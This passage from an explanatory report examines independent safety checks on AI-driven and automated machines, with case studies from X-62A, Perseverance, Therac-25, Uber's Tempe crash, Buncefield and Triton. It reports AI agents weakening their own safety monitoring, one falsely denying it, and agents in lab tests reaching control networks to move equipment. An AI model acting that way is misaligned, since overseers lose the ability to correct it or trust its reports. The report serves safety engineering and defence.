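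This arrangement let the team revise the agents quickly. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of its opponent at 1,200 miles per hour.

According to DARPA, the pilots never needed the safety switch during the dogfights. This is a real count of interventions, but it comes from few flights. Even if all 21 flights had included a dogfight, zero interventions would be consistent with pilots needing the switch on as many as 13 percent of flights. The count also leaves out the times the automatic limits disconnected an agent. DARPA's announcement did not give that number, which would be better evidence of how the agents behaved near the edge of the envelope.

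### Rover drives that engineers checked on Earth

Nobody on Earth can stop a Mars rover in time, because a radio signal takes many minutes to arrive. The main checks on an AI's plan therefore have to come before transmission. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Anthropic's model Claude had planned. Claude studied orbital images and terrain slope data, placed waypoints, and wrote the drive in the rover's command language.

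Before sending AI-generated commands to a rover, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran them through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route themselves. The rover's own software can detect obstacles and stop a drive that exceeds its limits, which provides a last check if the simulation got the conditions wrong.

The published account of the drives describes what a check changed, which accounts of the other cases mostly do not. The engineers made only minor corrections to the plans. Pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not received, showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so the engineers divided that part of the route into finer steps. This correction came from better information about the ground rather than better reasoning, much as a fresh level reading can correct a sensible request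 to fill the tank. Two drives are too few to estimate how often such corrections would be needed, and each drive had more expert attention than a factory could give to every command.

### A humanoid in a car factory

In February 2026, Toyota's Canadian manufacturing company agreed to use Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, after a year-long pilot at its plant in Ontario. The robot's task is to unload plastic bins of parts from an automated cart. Its software controls how it walks, reaches and lifts. A separate safety PLC can trigger a controlled stop, and anyone holding the robot's wireless control pendant can trigger an emergency stop.

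Digit works in an area separated from people. This separation probably protects them more than the safety PLC does, because Digit still relies on its balance software during a controlled stop. The draft ISO 25785-1 is meant to address this problem. The announcement of the agreement did not include how often Digit had stopped or fallen during the pilot, or whether the safety PLC or a person had ordered the stops.

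### Counting the interventions

| System | What the AI commands | Main check outside the AI | Who can override | Interventions published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling equipment, every five minutes | Local control system | Site operators | None |
| Yokkaichi plant | Two valves | Limits and interlocks in the control system; emergency shutdown | Plant operators | No manual takeovers in 840 hours |
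| Mercedes-Benz CLA | Steering, brakes and power | Conventional driving stack | Driver | None |
| X-62A | Combat manoeuvres | Flight-envelope limits | Safety pilots | No use of the switch in dogfights |
| Perseverance | A route and its drive commands | Simulation and engineers on Earth | Engineers, before transmission | Minor changes, one described |
| Digit | Walking and handling bins | Safety PLC and a separate work area | Staff with a stop button | None |

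In most of these systems, the owner added the AI on top of existing controls and limited it to a narrow task. The data centre, the chemical plant and the aircraft could all run without it. The car is the main exception, since its makers had to build a second driving system as a fallback, and Tesla decided against relying on one. Perseverance differs because people approve the whole plan before the machine moves. Digit cannot return to an older walking controller, so its fallback is to stop.

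None of these records shows that the AI would have been safe by itself. Suppose two agents each run a mixing tank for a year behind an interlock that has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to block each hazardous command. The first agent issues one hazardous command and the second issues 100. The first has a 99.9 percent chance of a year without an overfill, and the second still has a 90.5 percent chance (0.999<sup>100</sup> = 0.905). An owner who knew only that there had been no overfill could hardly tell the agents apart, but could do so from the interlock's log, which would list 1 blocked command for the first agent and 100 for the second.

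To be useful, such a log has to record the total number of commands and every refusal or alteration, along with the check responsible and the state of the machine at the time. An engineer can then work out how many refusals were correct. A hundred refusals at 96 percent full would show that the agent was dangerous, while a hundred at 50 percent would more likely point to a faulty level sensor or a badly written rule. The log should also include times when operators nearly intervened, such as the phone calls at Yokkaichi, since an operator who wants to stop the AI may have noticed something that no sensor measures.

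## Accidents and field records of checks removed, bypassed or failed

A machine's protective circuits can leave a record of blocked commands that nobody recognises. In the 1980s, students at a University of Chicago centre trained on the Therac-20, a machine that treats cancer with electrons or X-rays. Whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. The centre's physicist, Frank Borger, eventually found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered a software fault, and that the protective circuits were blocking the beam. The same fault had already killed two patients treated with a newer model, the Therac-25.

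### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive radiation overdoses that the Therac-25 gave between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine could treat shallow tissue with an electron beam, or send a much stronger beam into a metal target to make X-rays for deeper tissue. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. An X-ray-strength beam was dangerous when the turntable was set for electrons, because nothing weakened or spread the beam before it reached the patient.

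The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. Its hardware could work without the computer, which only added convenience. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied more on software for safety in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection.

In March 1986, a radiotherapy operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons and started the treatment. One part of the program was still setting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about 8 seconds, and a programming error made it miss changes during most of that time. Another part moved the turntable to match the corrected entry. The machine therefore combined an X-ray beam with the turntable position for electrons. No check compared the two, and the screen showed that the beam was ready.

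The prescribed dose was 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations estimated that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. The intense beam overwhelmed the machine's detectors, so the display showed far too little radiation. The operator, who was used to harmless pauses, pressed the key to continue, and the beam hit the patient again. He died five months later. A second patient at the same hospital died after a similar overdose in April.

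AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the first Tyler accident and could not reproduce the fault. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist and the operator found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the entry quickly, as a practised operator would, so slow testing would have missed it no matter how long it went on.

AECL's safety estimates were also falsely reassuring. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the company blamed a small position switch, modified it and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, later developed burns, staff ruled out a machine fault partly because of that claim.

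A second overdose at Yakima, in January 1987, had a different cause. The software checked the turntable only when a one-byte counter was not zero, and the counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. A patient who should have received 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes the company had planned after Tyler, but not yet installed, would have prevented this accident too. They included a circuit that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software, so it can stop an overdose even if nobody has found the bug that causes it.

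The US Food and Drug Administration also demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. Leveson and Turner conclude that designers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Their evidence has gaps, since nobody established which software errors, if any, caused three of the six overdoses. But the comparison between the Therac-25 and the Therac-20 is unusually clear, because the two machines had the same fault but different protections.

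Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that three decades after the Therac-25 accidents, software still often replaced hardware interlocks and often controlled those that remained. Leveson also warned that software that is safe in one context may not be safe when reused in another.

### Tempe: factory braking that Uber switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The following sequence of events comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

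| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 | The system reclassifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | The system detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
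| 1.2 | 43 | The system recognises an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40 | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

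Volvo had fitted the car with a separate system that warned the driver and braked for pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the computer was driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize braking commands.

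Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path and speed. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. According to the NTSB, the system handled pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, about the car's speed, and could cut that speed by at most 28 mph. That would leave an impact speed of about 15 mph rather than under 10. But a separate track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research supports the main conclusion. An ordinary Volvo of the same model either avoided a moving dummy or slowed considerably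 before hitting it.

Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's recognised the emergency. The two systems differed more in how they responded. Uber's engineers feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so they had the system wait one second, and then brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. They also let braking increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching the permitted maximum of 7 took 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained before impact. Even without the one-second wait, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph instead of 39.

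The operator was the only remaining check. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It also criticised Uber for removing a second operator about five months earlier and for rarely reviewing the video from inside its cars. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and the task gets harder as the AI becomes more reliable.

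When Uber resumed road tests nine months after the crash, it kept Volvo's warning and braking active. It had resolved the conflict between the two systems by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo to set priorities between the two braking commands. Uber also ended the one-second wait, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and put two people in each car. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The company reported no rise in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 before the crash.

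### Buncefield: a switch that its own test could disable

The petrol tank that overflowed at Buncefield had a high-level switch separate from its ordinary gauge, much like the mixing tank's float switch. *Buncefield*, the 2011 account of the causes by Britain's regulators, the Competent Authority, explains why neither device stopped the flow.

Petrol began entering the tank from a pipeline at 6.50 pm on 10 December 2005. At 3.05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the control room's screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The gauge's three alarms all depended on this reading, and none sounded. The tank overflowed at 5.37 am, about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. A simple comparison of the constant level with the continuing delivery would have revealed the fault well before the overflow, and later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm for this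 mismatch.

The separate switch should have closed the pipeline's valves. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the contractor's staff thought the padlock was only there to deter tampering and did not fit it. After a test, the lever could stay in, or fall into, a position where the switch could not respond to the rising petrol.

The switch could therefore pass a test and be useless as soon as the technician left, so the regular tests gave false confidence. The usual calculation that more frequent tests reduce the time a protection is out of action holds only if each test leaves the equipment working. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from falling even without a padlock. This is a better remedy than a warning in the manual, which the next technician may not have read.

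The gauge had already stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors often freed it by raising it and letting it settle again, and did not always log the fault. The Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge and the inoperative switch each made the depot depend more on the other. The screen also had an emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and some supervisors did not know this. To stop the pipeline that was filling the tank, they had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site.

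More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded. The regulators think the spark probably came from the firewater pump, which started when someone pressed the fire alarm. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. HSE, one of the investigating regulators, says on its *Buncefield response* page that courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

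The hardware failed here as completely as the software did in the Therac-25. The mixing tank's float switch is worth having only if someone lifts the float, confirms that the valve closes, and then confirms that the float can move freely again.

### Triton: a safety controller within reach of the network

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached an engineering workstation that could program the plant's safety controllers, and tried to install their own code. The controllers were separate from the ordinary control system, as IEC 61511 encourages, but were still reachable over the network. Some controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the process down safely. The shutdown led investigators to the malware, which became known as Triton.

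The command in this case was to change the safety program, which is more dangerous than a command to open a valve because a controller running altered logic could fail to respond to a high pressure or a high level later. The check was a physical key switch on the front of each controller. The switch blocks program changes from the network when set to "Run" and allows them when set to "Program". NIST advises plants to keep the key at "Run" except during programming, but at the Saudi plant it was at "Program" when the intruders arrived.

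When the key is in the right position, no one can change the protection without going to the cabinet to turn the key. An intruder in another country cannot turn it, even with stolen passwords, and neither can an AI agent on the network. But an engineer also has to walk to the cabinet for every change, which gives people a reason to leave the key at "Program".

The key gives weaker protection than a disconnected cable because the controller's firmware reads the key's position. US government analysts found that Triton, once installed, could keep working whatever the key's position. Plants therefore have to keep the key at "Run" before any such malware is installed, and the controllers' manufacturer, Schneider Electric, recommended an alarm on the operator's screen whenever the key is at "Program".

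### Guards that workers defeat

Workers also defeat machine guards during ordinary production. A 2006 study by the German accident insurers' association, then called HVBG, estimated that people had permanently or temporarily defeated about 37 percent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, and it attributed about a quarter of accidents at machines to this. The figures are rough because they come from questionnaires rather than inspections of a random sample of machines. They are also old and cover one industry in one country. Even if the true share were half as large, defeating a guard would still be routine.

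The reasons were mostly practical. Many guards suited automatic production but got in the way when workers were setting up a machine, changing tools or looking for a fault. If a guard adds 30 seconds to a task done 40 times a shift, it adds 20 minutes to the shift. In a 2019 review, the Canadian researchers Haghighi, Chinniah and Jocelyn studied the motives for bypassing guards rather than the rates, and grouped the incentives under ergonomics, productivity, behaviour, the machine and its safeguards, and the company's climate.

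ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, now gives designers a way to find out in advance why workers might defeat a guard. Designers list the tasks that people do in each operating mode, then ask whether each task is possible with the guard working and how much easier or faster it would be without the guard. If a task is impossible with the guard in place, the design needs changing, because workers will almost certainly defeat the guard.

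Bypasses also make a guard less reliable than its rating. Suppose an interlock is rated to fail 1 time in 100, but workers bypass it for a tenth of the machine's operating hours. The chance that it won't work when needed is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11 percent. A better interlock could lower that to 10 percent at best, whereas letting workers do their tasks without a bypass could lower it to about 1 percent.

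The same method would suit a gateway in front of an AI agent. If cleaning the mixing tank requires a command that the gateway refuses, someone will eventually give the agent a second route to the PLC. A cleaning mode with its own limits and a timer that ends it would remove the reason to do so.

### When the AI can change the check

OpenAI disclosed that its agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one agent then falsely denied having done so (ABC News, October 2026). *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests in an isolated laboratory, where the consultancy Booz Allen found that AI agents could reach an industrial control network and move physical equipment.

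Neither finding shows how often an agent in a working plant would interfere with a check, because OpenAI's cases concerned software monitoring and Booz Allen set its agents objectives in a laboratory. Both are still a good reason not to rely on instructions to stop an agent from interfering with its own limits, since one concerns an agent misreading what it may do and the other concerns what an agent can do once it has a route to those limits.

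Only an account that the agent cannot use, on a computer it cannot reach, should be able to change a check. An agent may propose a new filling limit for a tank, but a person should review the proposal and load it separately. For a safety controller, that person should also have to turn a key. The record of the change has to come from the controller or gateway, because the agent's own report may be false.

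People also need limits on their authority to change alarm settings. At Buncefield, all control room staff could alter the gauge's alarm settings, although investigators found no sign that this contributed to the explosion.

### Five ways to lose a check

| Cause | Case | How the protection was lost | A similar failure at the mixing tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Therac-25 | The maker relied on software for what hardware used to do | A redesign drops the float switch because the PLC already reads the level |
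| Disabled | Tempe | The factory braking conflicted with the new driving system | An installer turns off the PLC's level limit because it interrupts the agent |
| Untested in its working position | Buncefield | Nobody confirmed that the switch still worked after its test | A technician ties the float down for a test and leaves it tied |
| Reachable | Triton | The safety controllers accepted program changes over the network | The agent's computer can load a new PLC program |
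| Inconvenient | Defeated machine guards | The guard made ordinary work slow or impossible | Operators bridge the float's contact because foam keeps tripping it |

Convenience may be a motive in more than one case. Uber suppressed emergency braking to avoid the inconvenience of false alarms, and leaving a key at "Program" may save an engineer a trip to the controller. But Triton is the only case in the table that needed an intruder. In the others, designers, contractors or employees with legitimate access removed or disabled the check. Passwords and locked cabinets would have done little to stop them. A review of each change might have done more, if the reviewer had asked which accident the old check prevented and what would prevent it now.

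Case reports are much more useful for learning how a check came to be missing than for estimating how often checks fail. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The company's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents across its test fleet, but we can't tell from a list of crashes how many times the system misclassified a pedestrian who then got out of the way.

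Investigators also cannot rank the five places for a check from accident files alone. Suppose 10,000 tanks have float switches and 10 of them overflow because the switch fails, while 100 tanks rely on a gateway alone and 5 overflow. The files would contain twice as many float switch failures as gateway failures, although the tanks with gateways overflowed 50 times as often. To compare the checks, an investigator would need to know how many tanks of each kind there were and how many hazardous commands each check had stopped. Plants seldom record how many commands were stopped, because there is no accident to investigate when a valve closes in time.
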